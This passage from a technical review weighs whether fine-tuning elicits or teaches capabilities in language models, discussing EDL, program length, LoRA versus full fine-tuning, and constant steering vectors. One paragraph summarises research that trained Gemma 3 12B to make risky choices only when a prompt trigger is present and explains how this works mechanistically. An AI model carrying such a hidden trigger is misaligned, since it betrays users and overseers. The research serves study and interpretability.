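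Donoway and colleagues state that EDL measures improvement in prediction, whatever caused it, and that models with similar EDL may have very different internal representations. EDL therefore can't show whether a mechanism existed before training. Their theory covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet apply to the reinforcement learning that produced the 13-parameter result.

### Changing what the model knows first

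Researchers can test whether a low EDL comes from prior knowledge by controlling what the model knows beforehand. If they instead infer from fast learning that the model already had a skill, the argument risks being circular. *Bits That Count* reports controlled experiments in which EDL patterns depended causally on whether the model had relevant knowledge. When it did, a few bits in a single example often produced a large share of the model's best performance.

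The multiplication experiment described earlier, from the companion study to Donoway and colleagues' theory, is an example. Teaching the skill first reduced the information needed for a related task. It also changed the curve from the early rise the researchers associate with teaching to the steady fall they associate with elicitation. When they shuffled the labels, the EDL fell to nearly zero, so the measure was responding to structure in the data and not just to the amount of training.

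This is the closest thing to a causal test in the literature on how much information fine-tuning needs. But the update could need fewer bits either because the model reuses the old mechanism or because it already has parts that make a new one easier to build.

Varying how much the two tasks overlap would help separate these explanations. To handle a new notation for multiplication, the model has to learn little more than how to connect it to the existing circuit. Computing compound interest, for example, overlaps less because multiplication is only one step in a longer procedure. If the saving were just as large for compound interest, a low EDL couldn't mean that the whole capability was already there. Disabling the multiplication circuit after the second round of training would show whether the new task depends on it.

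The companion study also found that an update that carries more bits doesn't always need more trained parameters. LoRA began to do clearly worse than full fine-tuning when the EDL per trained parameter passed a threshold, which was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and above 1 bit for teaching. By these figures, eliciting a capability that takes 100 bits would need 1,000 to 10,000 trained parameters to match full fine-tuning, while teaching one that takes 1,000 bits would need fewer than 1,000. Donoway and colleagues say the theoretical basis for the thresholds is still an open question. If the thresholds hold up, the number of trained parameters needed is a poor way to identify elicitation, even if a small number of bits is a good sign of it.

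### The shortest program that does the task

EDL depends on one particular course of training. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a measure that doesn't. The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it how to present them. To make this precise, they define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score:

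C(T, s | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least s on task T, given weights θ

The program can use the model's weights, which don't count toward its length. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a long program without a pretrained model but only a short program with one.

No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers wrote three kinds of programs and measured their lengths. Each length is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program, since a shorter one may exist.

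- A prompt program stores instructions or worked examples and places them before each question.
- A data program stores compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs.
- A parameter program stores the trained numbers of an adapter.

The examples stored in a data program correspond to the message from sender to receiver in EDL, except that the program must also contain the questions. Prompts, data programs and adapters are all measured in bits, so their lengths can be compared directly. For Olmo3-7B on GSM8K, prompts gave the best results at the shortest lengths, data programs at intermediate lengths and adapters at the longest.

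Short programs raised GSM8K scores substantially. Before adaptation, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Much of that length is ordinary code. The script for a prompt program takes 3,704 bits, so if this was a prompt program, the prompt took only about 650. That is three times the size of the 13-parameter update and enough room for a new procedure, though not for an arithmetic textbook.

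### Gigabytes before post-training, kilobytes after

Other results from the same study seem to suggest the opposite. The pretrained version of SmolLM3, which has three billion weights, reached its best GSM8K score of 58.4% only with a program of about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Olmo3-7B needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits, or 625 kilobytes, to reach its best score. After post-training, making the program longer than 10⁴ bits, just over one kilobyte, made little difference. If pretraining had already supplied the capability, it is unclear why SmolLM3 needed gigabytes to bring it out.

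Part of the answer is that the program's size in gigabytes reflects how the researchers encoded the solution. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take 4.8 × 10¹⁰ bits, so the program was about as long as a new set of weights. The GSM8K training data compress to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, or four megabytes. A program that contained the data and repeated the same training would in principle produce the same weights and be less than a thousandth as long.

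The size of the update needed also depends on the target score. Olmo3-32B reached 72.2% with half a kilobyte and 78.4% with a program of about 150 kilobytes. The last few points can require hundreds of times as many bytes as all the earlier gains, as in the logistic curve for gap recovery in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*. The same model can therefore need only a few kilobytes to reach a lower target but megabytes to reach its best score.

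That still leaves a gap of about 500 times between the pretrained and post-trained versions of Olmo3-7B. Vergara-Browne and colleagues interpret it as post-training making existing knowledge easier to reach. They also note that the post-training of both models included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction-following test, which could explain part of the effect. Post-training may have moved information from the program into the weights, so that a user of the post-trained model needs only a short program.

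Both accounts predict the same drop in program length. A short program for a post-trained model is therefore evidence about pretraining and post-training together, and can't show which one supplied the capability. The same limitation applies to the 13-parameter result, because Alibaba had already post-trained the model.

The best program found for an Olmo3-7B with random weights scored 1.1% on GSM8K, compared with 67.6% for the pretrained version. But a program of about 14 gigabytes could contain the whole fine-tuned model, ignore the random weights, and also score 67.6%. The 1.1% result shows that the researchers' training methods couldn't find a good solution from random weights and the available data, but it doesn't rule out a good program of that length.

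For the same reason, Vergara-Browne and colleagues can't measure how much information a pretrained model contains about a task. That amount is the difference in length between the shortest program that does the task without the model and the shortest one that does it with the model, and they have no good estimate of the length without the model. Even an exact figure wouldn't show whether fine-tuning reuses existing mechanisms. For example, the Python interpreter greatly shortens a program for finding common divisors, but the procedure is still in the program rather than in the interpreter.

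### Short updates and unseen problems

A small number of bits does guarantee something else, that a model's success on its training problems will mostly carry over to new ones. There are so few short updates that it is unlikely that any of them would do well on thousands of training problems by luck. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* turns this into a formula. With m training problems and many sampled answers to each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

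accuracy on new problems ≥ accuracy on training problems − √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

Here C is the size of the compressed update in bits. For C = 208, 7,500 problems and δ = 0.05, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. A model that solved 91% of its training problems would be almost certain to solve at least 80% of new ones from the same source. For a rank-one adapter with three million 16-bit numbers, the penalty is more than 4,000 points, too large to guarantee any accuracy on new problems. Such adapters still generalise well in practice.

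The researchers obtained useful accuracy guarantees for Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a rank-64 LoRA adapter by reinforcement learning, then trained a TinyLoRA update to imitate the resulting model token by token. They rounded each of the update's numbers to one of five values. The small update kept 84–97% of the larger adapter's accuracy, and the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the untuned model.

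The paper concludes that fine-tuning gave the model new capabilities. But the guarantee concerns only accuracy, and would be the same if fine-tuning had brought out capabilities the model already had. Some of the gain may also come from learning the answer format, since the general-knowledge test counted an answer as correct only if the model put it in a special box.

The experiment is better evidence that finding a solution is different from storing it. Training TinyLoRA directly by reinforcement learning for the same number of steps gave training rewards about 10% lower than training it to imitate the larger adapter. The small update could therefore store a better solution than reinforcement learning found on its own. When a tiny update fails, the only problem may be the search, not how much the update can store. A successful update may also depend on a search that used far more information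 than the update contains.

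## Whether ordinary fine-tuning is low-dimensional

Premise 2 is that ordinary fine-tuning, which can change every weight, does the same thing as the restricted version. A successful restricted run proves only that a low-dimensional solution exists, and unrestricted training might never find it.

### Enough dimensions, rank, and effect on behaviour

The d90 measures how many dimensions are enough to reach 90% of full fine-tuning's performance. It doesn't describe the update that ordinary fine-tuning makes. The difference between the tuned and the pretrained weights is a single vector, so it always spans one dimension in weight space. Researchers therefore usually measure the rank of the change to each weight matrix.

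The part of an update that affects behaviour may have a much lower rank than the whole update. Suppose the inputs to a matrix have no component in a certain direction. Fine-tuning could still change how the matrix acts on that direction, which may raise the rank of the update without affecting any output. So neither a high rank nor a low d90 settles whether premise 2 is true.

### Few changed weights, nearly full rank

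Mukherjee and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged in the models they compared, yet the updates had nearly full rank. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By the same test, supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. The source of the training text seems to matter more than the method. Supervised training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged. A method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers left about 7% unchanged when the answers were unlike the model's own.

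Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a reinforcement learning run, this time freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model solved 72.2% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 69.8% for the first. The two models matched on 90.5% of their weights, but about 80% had to match because neither run changed them, so roughly half of the trained weights matched. The restricted run still adjusted more than a billion weights, and choosing them required a complete unrestricted run.

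Much of the sparsity comes from rounding. These models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. It loses changes smaller than about 1/256 of a weight, according to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026). A weight of 0.02 can therefore look unchanged until it has changed by about 0.00008, although the training software often tracks smaller changes in a more precise copy. With a test designed for this format, *The Path Not Taken* found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6–18.8% unchanged. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

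*The Path Not Taken* argues that the pretrained weights also influence which weights change during training. Separate runs from the same model tend to change the same weights, but this overlap fell to chance in layers whose internal coordinates the researchers had rotated without changing what the model computes. However, rotation also changes which weights are small, and small weights are the least likely to have their updates lost to rounding. Rounding could therefore explain at least part of this result.

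Rounding also makes the rank figures less informative. Tiny rounding errors scattered across a matrix can turn a rank-one change into a full-rank one, so an update with 99% of the maximum rank may have only a few directions that matter.

### What low-rank training leaves out

A more useful measure ignores the weakest directions. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) counted how many rank-one pieces account for 90% of an update's squared size. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code. The count was 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA adapter, even at the first checkpoint, and it rose with further training. Adding random noise to a weight matrix gives a similar spread of strengths across directions, so some of this rank may be noise.

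Noise can't be the whole explanation, because limiting the rank also cost performance on the largest datasets. These are the best scores in each setting:

| Training data | Test | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Writing programs | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematical web pages | GSM8K | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming questions with answers | Writing programs | 49.8% | 49.7% |
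| Mathematics questions with answers | GSM8K | 63.4% | 64.2% |

At rank 256, an adapter for this model has about 640 million trained parameters, so "low-rank" does not mean small here. On the programming questions, a rank-16 adapter reached only 35.8% after four passes through the data.

On the programming questions, rank-256 LoRA scored as well as full fine-tuning, and the model lost less of its earlier ability in common-sense reasoning and school science. The fully tuned model also produced fewer distinct programs than the LoRA model when it attempted the same problem 50 times.

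Biderman and colleagues show that full fine-tuning doesn't typically find low-rank solutions, but they note that their analysis doesn't rule out such solutions. They measured the rank of updates only for training on raw code, and updates from question-and-answer data might have a lower rank.

The gradients of full fine-tuning also have many more dimensions than LoRA allows. *Gradient Intrinsic Dimensionality Alignment* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) estimated the number of dimensions from entropy, which measures how evenly the gradient's strength is spread across directions. In a common version of such an estimate, ten equally strong directions count as ten, while one direction with 90% of the total strength and a hundred that share the rest count as only about 2.2. The paper's estimates exceeded LoRA's rank, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Matching each adapter's rank to the gradient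 in its layer, without adding parameters overall, improved scores on language, mathematics and programming tests.

A gradient can have many dimensions because of details that don't matter for the task, so the more telling result is that giving LoRA access to more of them helps. A small change to a rank-one update b aᵀ has the form

(change in b) aᵀ + b (change in a)ᵀ

In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, such changes span 8,191 of about 16.8 million directions. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) takes the part of the full gradient that LoRA can't reach in this way and applies it directly to the frozen weights. This consistently improved on LoRA and narrowed the gap to full fine-tuning, so some of the directions that LoRA excludes are useful in ordinary training.

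### New directions that cause forgetting

LoRA can also change a matrix in ways that full fine-tuning doesn't. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) split weight matrices into rank-one pieces before and after tuning and compared the pieces' output directions. They call a direction in the tuned matrix an intruder dimension if its cosine similarity to every pretrained direction is below a threshold. Cosine similarity is one for parallel directions and zero for perpendicular ones. In a matrix with 4,096 pretrained directions, a direction spread evenly over all of them has a similarity of only 1/64 to each, which easily falls below the threshold.

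"LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning: An Illusion of Equivalence" studied RoBERTa-base on six classification tasks and Llama models tuned for code, mathematics and chat. LoRA produced many intruder dimensions among the ten strongest directions of each weight matrix, while full fine-tuning produced almost none. In the mathematics model, the intruder dimensions disappeared when LoRA's rank was 2,048. Full fine-tuning mostly made small adjustments to directions that were already strong.

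Models with more intruder dimensions tended to forget more, which for RoBERTa meant a higher loss on pretraining text. Across checkpoints and learning rates on one task, the number of intruder dimensions had a rank correlation of 0.971 with that loss but no significant correlation with task accuracy. For Llama-2-7B, the correlation with forgetting was weaker, at 0.59.

Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruder dimensions cause forgetting. In a Llama model tuned for mathematics, they cut the strongest intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength. This reduced forgetting by a third and accuracy by 0.1%. Weakening pretrained directions of similar strength made forgetting worse.

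After training on a single task, models usually forgot less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, despite LoRA's intruder dimensions, though high learning rates could reverse this. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on six tasks in turn, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the first task, but performance on earlier tasks then fell faster with LoRA, especially at low ranks.

Judged by intruder dimensions, full fine-tuning preserves the pretrained structure better than LoRA does, even though it changes far more parameters. This undermines the assumption that a more restricted update must stay closer to the pretrained model. But an intruder dimension isn't necessarily a new mechanism, since a new direction in a weight matrix might feed an existing circuit.

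### Does training stay in a small subspace?

Even if the final update has a high rank, the path that training takes might occupy few dimensions. Zhang, Liu and Shao (2023), in *Fine-tuning Happens in Tiny Subspaces*, tested this with BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. They fully fine-tuned each model on eight tasks, usually saved 32 checkpoints, and used the main directions of that path as a subspace for a second run. The second run trained 32 numbers in each of the 12 layers (64 for the largest task). These are average scores:

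| What training can change | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the 12 layers | 69.8 | 57.0 |
| Random subspace | 72.5 | 71.1 |
| Subspace from the full run | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Everything | 82.1 | 85.4 |

The subspace from the full run recovers 93% of the gap between the first and last rows for BERT and 96% for RoBERTa. However, the embeddings and the classification layer remained fully trainable, which adds tens of millions of trainable parameters to the few hundred in the other layers.

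The path would also have looked low-dimensional however training had gone, because any 32 checkpoints lie in a space of at most 32 dimensions. The researchers also chose the subspace after the full run had already found a solution. Subspaces taken from other tasks are a fairer test. Fine-tuning in them scored 4 to 10 points lower on average than fine-tuning in a task's own subspace, but still generally beat fine-tuning in random ones, so the paths for different tasks have something in common.

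In an earlier paper, *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018), Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer observed that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply, about as many as there are classes. They suggested that learning may happen mostly in this small, slowly changing subspace.

A loss with two weights shows how this inference can fail:

loss = ½(1000x² + y²)

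At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the gradient is (10, 1), which points almost entirely along the stiff direction x. But x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.5, so training that can change only x removes at most an eleventh of the loss. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples, which repeatedly moves x away from zero, and the gradient keeps pointing back along x.

Small image and text classifiers behave the same way. Once their gradients lie mostly in the stiff directions, the loss stops falling if each step keeps only its component in those directions, but training works about as well as before if that component is removed. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) reports the same pattern when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them. Liang and colleagues suggest that a few stiff directions carry most of the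 improvement in fine-tuning. These results give a reason to doubt that this must be so, although they don't come from fine-tuned language models.

Training does work in some other small subspaces. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) measured how small changes to a network's starting weights affect its final weights. Training confined to about 750 directions in which such changes grow, or about 1,000 in which they shrink, reached nearly the same test loss as ordinary training. But finding these directions requires differentiating through a complete training run, so choosing them also depends on knowing how training turns out.

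### The strongest piece of a reinforcement learning update

The best evidence that only a small part of an ordinary update affects behaviour comes from reinforcement learning. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied models with 7 to 32 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning with no limit on the rank of the update. They kept only the strongest rank-one piece of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the whole update and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting models had about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests.

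Gap recovery would be nearly as high. For example, it would be 96% if the original model scored 60% and the trained model scored 80%. Supervised fine-tuning updates needed many more pieces.

The enlargement is a bigger problem. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (Ye, Dang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the weaker pieces hold almost all of the update's squared size, and that the strongest piece would have too little effect without being enlarged. If the strongest piece held 1% of the squared size, the procedure would make it ten times as strong as in the real update. The experiment therefore shows that the strongest piece is enough when enlarged, but the original gain may have come partly from the others. Cai and colleagues found that several of the others also improve reasoning substantially when used alone. Removing only the strongest piece and measuring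 how much of the gain remains would better test how much the trained model relies on it.

Reasoning scores also don't show whether a model has lost other abilities. Ye, Dang and colleagues took four models trained only by reinforcement learning and tested them on following instructions, general knowledge and safety. Keeping only the enlarged rank-one piece lowered 15 of the 16 scores. In a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, the score for following instructions fell from 53.4% to 46.7% and the safety score from 86.6% to 82.2%. They conclude that the weaker pieces preserve these abilities. The enlarged piece might instead damage them, which could be checked by testing that piece at several strengths.

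They also used reinforcement learning to train a rank-one LoRA adapter and compared it with the strongest rank-one piece of a full update. The cosine similarity was close to zero. For two rank-one matrices, cosine similarity is the similarity of their output directions multiplied by that of their input directions, so values of 0.3 and 0.05 would give only 0.015. The output directions agreed better than the input directions, but the LoRA update was clearly different from the strongest piece of the full update.

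### When a restricted result carries over

Two models with different weights may still work the same way. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that even models fully trained by reinforcement learning don't converge on shared main directions. If we compare a restricted run with only one full run, we could therefore mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the restriction. A fair comparison would include several full runs with different random seeds and test whether the restricted model differs from them more than they differ from one another.

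Matched task scores aren't enough either. In the million-weight example of random subspaces, the nearest solution was 10 units from the start, but the one found in a slice of 1,100 directions was more than 300 units away. Nearly all of that movement was along directions that were flat for the trained task. The same directions may be stiff for other tasks, so the restricted model could match ordinary fine-tuning on the trained task and behave quite differently elsewhere. The d90 would not reflect this difference, because it depends only on the trained task's score.

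Theory predicts a match in one case, when fine-tuning is linear and the random subspace is large enough to preserve the kernel. The bound from Malladi and colleagues covers the fine-tuning examples, but it can be extended to other inputs. With the loose tolerance of 0.5 used earlier, covering 100,000 inputs instead of 1,000 raises the required number of directions only from about 580 to 880. A tolerance of 0.1 would require about 12,000, far more than the d90 of RoBERTa-Large on MRPC. Much of supervised fine-tuning also isn't close to linear.

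Outside that case, the match has to be tested. The two models should give similar answers on inputs unlike the training data, including similar mistakes, and show a similar loss of old skills. They should also work alike internally, so disabling the same component should do similar damage to both, and activations copied from one should produce the same behaviour in the other. If a rank-one adapter passed these tests, what researchers learned from its few directions would probably hold for the fully tuned model, even if the two had almost no weight changes in common.

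## What small updates change inside the model

One direct test of reuse is to measure how much of an update's effect depends on the input. If fine-tuning only selects an ability the model already has, it could add the same signal for every question, whereas an update that computes something new for each question would have to add a signal that varies.

### The part of an update that never varies

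Gröger and colleagues split LoRA updates into a constant part and a varying part. Let z(x) be the activations that a weight matrix receives for input x, and μ their average over many inputs. A LoRA update ΔW then adds

ΔW z(x) = ΔW μ + ΔW (z(x) − μ)

to the matrix's output. The first term is the same vector for every input, and the second averages to zero. The researchers measured μ at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, on inputs that the adapter hadn't trained on.

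They trained rank-8 adapters for 18 models with 0.5 to 27 billion weights on 26 benchmarks. Seventeen were tasks with correct answers, such as sorting news articles by topic or answering medical exam questions. The other nine were behaviours. Four were traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, and three were transformations, such as returning the last word of the input. The last two were a letter cipher and a lookup table with arbitrary contents, which the model could learn only from the fine-tuning data. The researchers then ran each tuned model with only one part of its update and measured how much of LoRA's gain remained:

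| Benchmarks | Constant part only | Varying part only |
|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% |
| Traits | 88% | 33% |
| Transformations | 92% | 57% |
| Cipher and lookup table | 74% | 26% |

On the tasks, the change in a model's activations for a single input had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 with the average change over all inputs. A LoRA with random, untrained weights scores 0.84, so the 0.91 is weaker evidence than it appears. The random LoRA scores this high because activations for different inputs are already similar, and almost any matrix would map similar vectors, such as (10, 1) and (10, −1), to nearly the same direction. The evidence therefore has to come from running the models with part of the update removed.

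On the tasks, the two parts kept 85% and 61% of the gain, so either part can often produce most of it without the other. Other ways of removing the constant part left 75% or 84% of the gain. With activations averaged over the whole prompt instead of taken from the last token, the constant part kept 70% and the varying part 93%. So a constant is enough for most of the gain on these tasks, but the trained adapters don't depend on it. The dependence is much clearer for traits, the cipher and the lookup table.

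The timing of an adapter's effect also fits the idea of a signal that selects an ability. On six tasks and behaviours that required written answers, an adapter kept 83% of its gain when it was switched on only while the model read the prompt, but 12% when it was switched on only while the model wrote the rest of its answer.

### Training only a constant

Gröger and colleagues trained a constant change directly. Their shift adapter adds one vector after each layer, the same for every input and at every position in the text. Averaged over the 17 tasks and 18 models, it reached 74.6% accuracy, compared with 74.5% for rank-8 LoRA and 62.0% for the untuned models.

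The shift adapter trains 43,008 parameters in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights. That is far below LoRA's 9.2 million but about 200 times what RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC, so the form of the update is better evidence for reuse than its size. The adapter adds a constant vector, which contains no information about the question. If the tuned model answers "Paris" to one question and "Rome" to another, the frozen model must have computed the difference. This argument doesn't apply to updates in a random subspace, because they change how each layer responds to its input. Even a rank-one adapter adds an amount that depends on the input. The shift adapter therefore supports reuse without relying on premise 3, that new mechanisms need many degrees of freedom.

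However, a constant can start a computation that the frozen model never performed. Suppose the network with an OR unit and an AND unit outputs OR minus a third unit, which computes max(0, AND + c − 1). When c is 0, the third unit is 0 for every input, so the network outputs OR. When c is 1, the third unit equals AND, so the network outputs XOR. The constant c is the same for every input, and all the connections were there from the start. But disabling the third unit while c was 0 would have changed nothing, so on the causal reading, the constant has completed a new mechanism.

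Something similar seems to happen in a real model. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes training Gemma 3 12B to choose risky options only when the prompt contains a trigger. Adding the same vector at the last token of every prompt was enough for nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the same kind. When the researchers restored the base model's attention queries, which determine the positions the last token takes information from, the trigger stopped working. They tentatively suggest that the vector makes the last token attend to information already stored at the trigger's position. The frozen model detects the trigger, but the link from the trigger to the risky choice may be new.

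Pretraining is unlikely to build a complex skill that never runs, so a constant that brings out such a skill probably activates something the model uses on other inputs. The case for reuse is weaker when the change could be a single new link, since that is easier to get by accident.

The shift adapter and LoRA also solve largely the same questions. Of the questions that the untuned model got wrong and one method got right, the other method typically also solved 82%. The figure would be 51% if each method had solved a random selection of the untuned model's failures. Two LoRA runs with different random seeds agree no more often than the two methods do. The vectors are specific to their tasks. Each raised accuracy on its own task by about 12 points on average and lowered it on the other tasks by 0.4 points, as did a random vector of equal size.

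Many of these gains may not have required much learning. About a third of the total gain comes from DBpedia and AG News, two tasks that ask for the topic of an article. Average accuracy on DBpedia rose from 51% to 98.5%, probably because the untuned models could recognise the topics but didn't produce the expected labels. On the medical exam questions, which require specialist knowledge, both methods raised accuracy only from 51% to 54%.

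### A cipher in a constant vector

A constant vector can also store new information. Shift adapters learned both the cipher and the lookup table. In a test with larger tables, they got 216 of 300 entries right, but only 115 of 500. The entries were arbitrary, so they can't have come from pretraining.

Gröger and colleagues reply that testing on inputs absent from training distinguishes the two cases. They trained shift adapters on eight of a table's 26 keys. The tuned models answered 28% of prompts correctly when the key was one of those eight, and 0.1% when it was not. For the traits, training on eight examples produced 59% of the gain that training on 80 produced, measured on new instructions. They call a capacity "actualized" if a constant vector brings it out on unseen inputs, and memorised if the gain is limited to items from training.

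They also separated the operation of looking something up from the contents of the table. They averaged 24 shift adapters, each trained on a different table, to get a vector for the operation. With that vector in place, they trained a second vector to hold the entries of a particular table. With the operation vector alone, the model invented an entry in 98% of its answers, and the entry vector alone had no visible effect. With both, the model returned the right table's entries almost every time, and swapping in another table's entry vector made it return that table's entries. This is good evidence that the entry vector supplies data to a more general lookup process in the frozen model.

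The test is weak because its result depends on what counts as unseen. In another experiment, the model received a list of one to 12 invented words and had to give one of three answers, which a random table assigned by list length. Shift adapters scored 93–100% on lists of new words, but training had covered those lengths, and the assignment was as arbitrary as the cipher. Holding out some lengths would probably have changed the verdict from actualised to memorised. A newly built general rule would also work on unseen inputs, so the test can distinguish rules from stored items but not old rules from new ones.

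In a more useful check within the same experiment, the researchers tested whether a linear classifier could predict the right answer from the base model's activations before any tuning, across six rules and four models. The shift adapter scored 70–100% where the classifier succeeded, but stayed near the 33% expected from guessing where it failed, as on counting vowels. On the vowel rule, a rank-64 LoRA reached 52% and 55% in two models, while shift adapters scored 36% and 37%. A constant vector thus seems limited to information that the model already represents, whereas LoRA can sometimes compute more. But a model can represent the information a rule needs without already having the rule. The activations encoded the length of the list, for example, but the model couldn't have learned the random table in pretraining.

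### When constant vectors start to work

If constant vectors activate what pretraining has built, they should fail early in pretraining and succeed later. Gröger and colleagues tested this on 15 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published its intermediate weights. The earliest checkpoint is close to an unpretrained control. These are the average accuracies on the 17 tasks at five of the checkpoints. Always giving the most common answer scores 30%.

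| Tokens of pretraining | Untuned | Constant vectors | Rank-8 LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 28% | 30% | 32% |
| 9 billion | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| 105 billion | 33% | 45% | 45% |
| 449 billion | 47% | 65% | 65% |
| 3,896 billion | 56% | 72% | 72% |

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, constant vectors raised accuracy on the three text classification tasks from 57% to 86%, while accuracy on science and expert questions was no better than always giving the most common answer until after 105 billion tokens. Pretraining clearly supplies something these updates need. But LoRA fails at about the same checkpoints as the constant vectors, so these tasks can't show whether the two kinds of update need different things from the base model.

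A second set of targets can. The researchers trained the model to answer in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Thai, and counted how many of 42 such writing systems it used in most of its answers. The ranges cover three random seeds:

| Update | At 9 billion tokens | At 105 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full rank-8 LoRA | 40–42 | 42 |
| Its constant part only | 0 | 37–40 |
| Its varying part only | 0 | 0 |
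| Constant vectors trained directly | 7–8 | 38–41 |

After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA produced nearly every writing system, but neither part of its update produced any on its own. By 105 billion tokens, the constant part accounted for almost all of the update's effect. In Pythia-12B, a model from a different developer, rank-8 LoRA produced 39 or 40 of 40 writing systems after only 2.1 billion tokens. At that point, neither constant vectors nor two examples in the prompt produced any.

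An update of the same rank can therefore reach the same target in different ways. In the early checkpoints it seems to add something the model lacks, while in the later ones it seems closer to activating something the model already has. This is a strong reason not to infer reuse from low rank alone.

The score checks the script and rejects repetitive answers, but doesn't check that an answer is sensible. Also, if a constant vector fails to bring out an ability, that doesn't prove the ability is absent. In a separate comparison on OLMo at 9 billion tokens, two examples in the prompt got the model to write in 16 writing systems, while trained constant vectors got it to write in only five or six.

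### The comparison with full fine-tuning

Gröger and colleagues say that shift adapters also reproduce the behaviour of full fine-tuning, but the evidence for this is weaker. Full fine-tuning changes every weight, so they couldn't run its constant and varying parts separately as they did for LoRA, and compared the directions of activation changes instead. The cosine similarity between individual changes and their average was 0.90 for full fine-tuning and 0.91 for LoRA, but random weights also score 0.84, so the similar scores are little evidence for the claim.

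Full fine-tuning averaged 71.8% accuracy after 500 training steps, nearly three points below the shift adapter. This makes the adapter's constant vector useful in practice, but the comparison also doesn't show that the vector captures everything full fine-tuning can achieve with better training.

A closer test removed LoRA's rank limit while training the same matrices. The resulting updates had high rank and improved the traits as much as LoRA did. On average, their constant part alone kept 69% of the gain on traits and 74% on transformations, compared with 87% and 91% for LoRA. The share varied widely between models. Over these seven behaviours, it was 90% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct but only 2% in SmolLM2-1.7B. Findings about the constant part of a LoRA update therefore carry over only partly to unrestricted training, which is a problem for premise 2.

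### Better reasoning from the word "To"

Constant vectors also work for mathematical reasoning. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning and compared the results with full fine-tuning. These are scores on GSM8K after training on it:

| Model | Untuned | Constant vectors | Full fine-tuning | Gap recovery |
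|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.6% | 73.8% | 78.9% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.3% | 79.9% | 86.5% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.1% | 70.4% | 76.5% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66.0% | 87.2% | 87.2% | 100% |

The paper concludes that the base models already had the reasoning skills. This rests on the working assumption that a vector can only amplify features the network already contains, which the stored ciphers show isn't true in general. Two of the untuned scores are also close to zero, probably because an answer counted only if the model put it in a special box. If so, the vectors close part of the gap by getting the model to use the right format.

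In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that adding such a vector in the last layer alone of Qwen2.5-Math-7B closed more than half the gap to full training. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely and others less. It mainly made the model begin its answer with "To". When the researchers instead left the model untuned and added "To" to the end of each prompt, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector.

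This is nearly the most direct evidence possible for the behavioural reading. The word "To" contains no information about the problem or how to solve it, so the model must already have been able to solve the extra problems. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding word was "Step", and the last-layer vector closed much less of the gap.

A vector one layer earlier improved Qwen's accuracy more and worked differently, acting mainly through the feed-forward part of the last layer without changing the attention patterns. Besides "To", it made words such as "calculations" more likely, as well as the symbols that begin a comment in Python code. Vectors trained at other layers gave similar gains. But their effects on a later layer were nearly perpendicular to the vector trained there, so there are apparently several ways to improve the model's answers.

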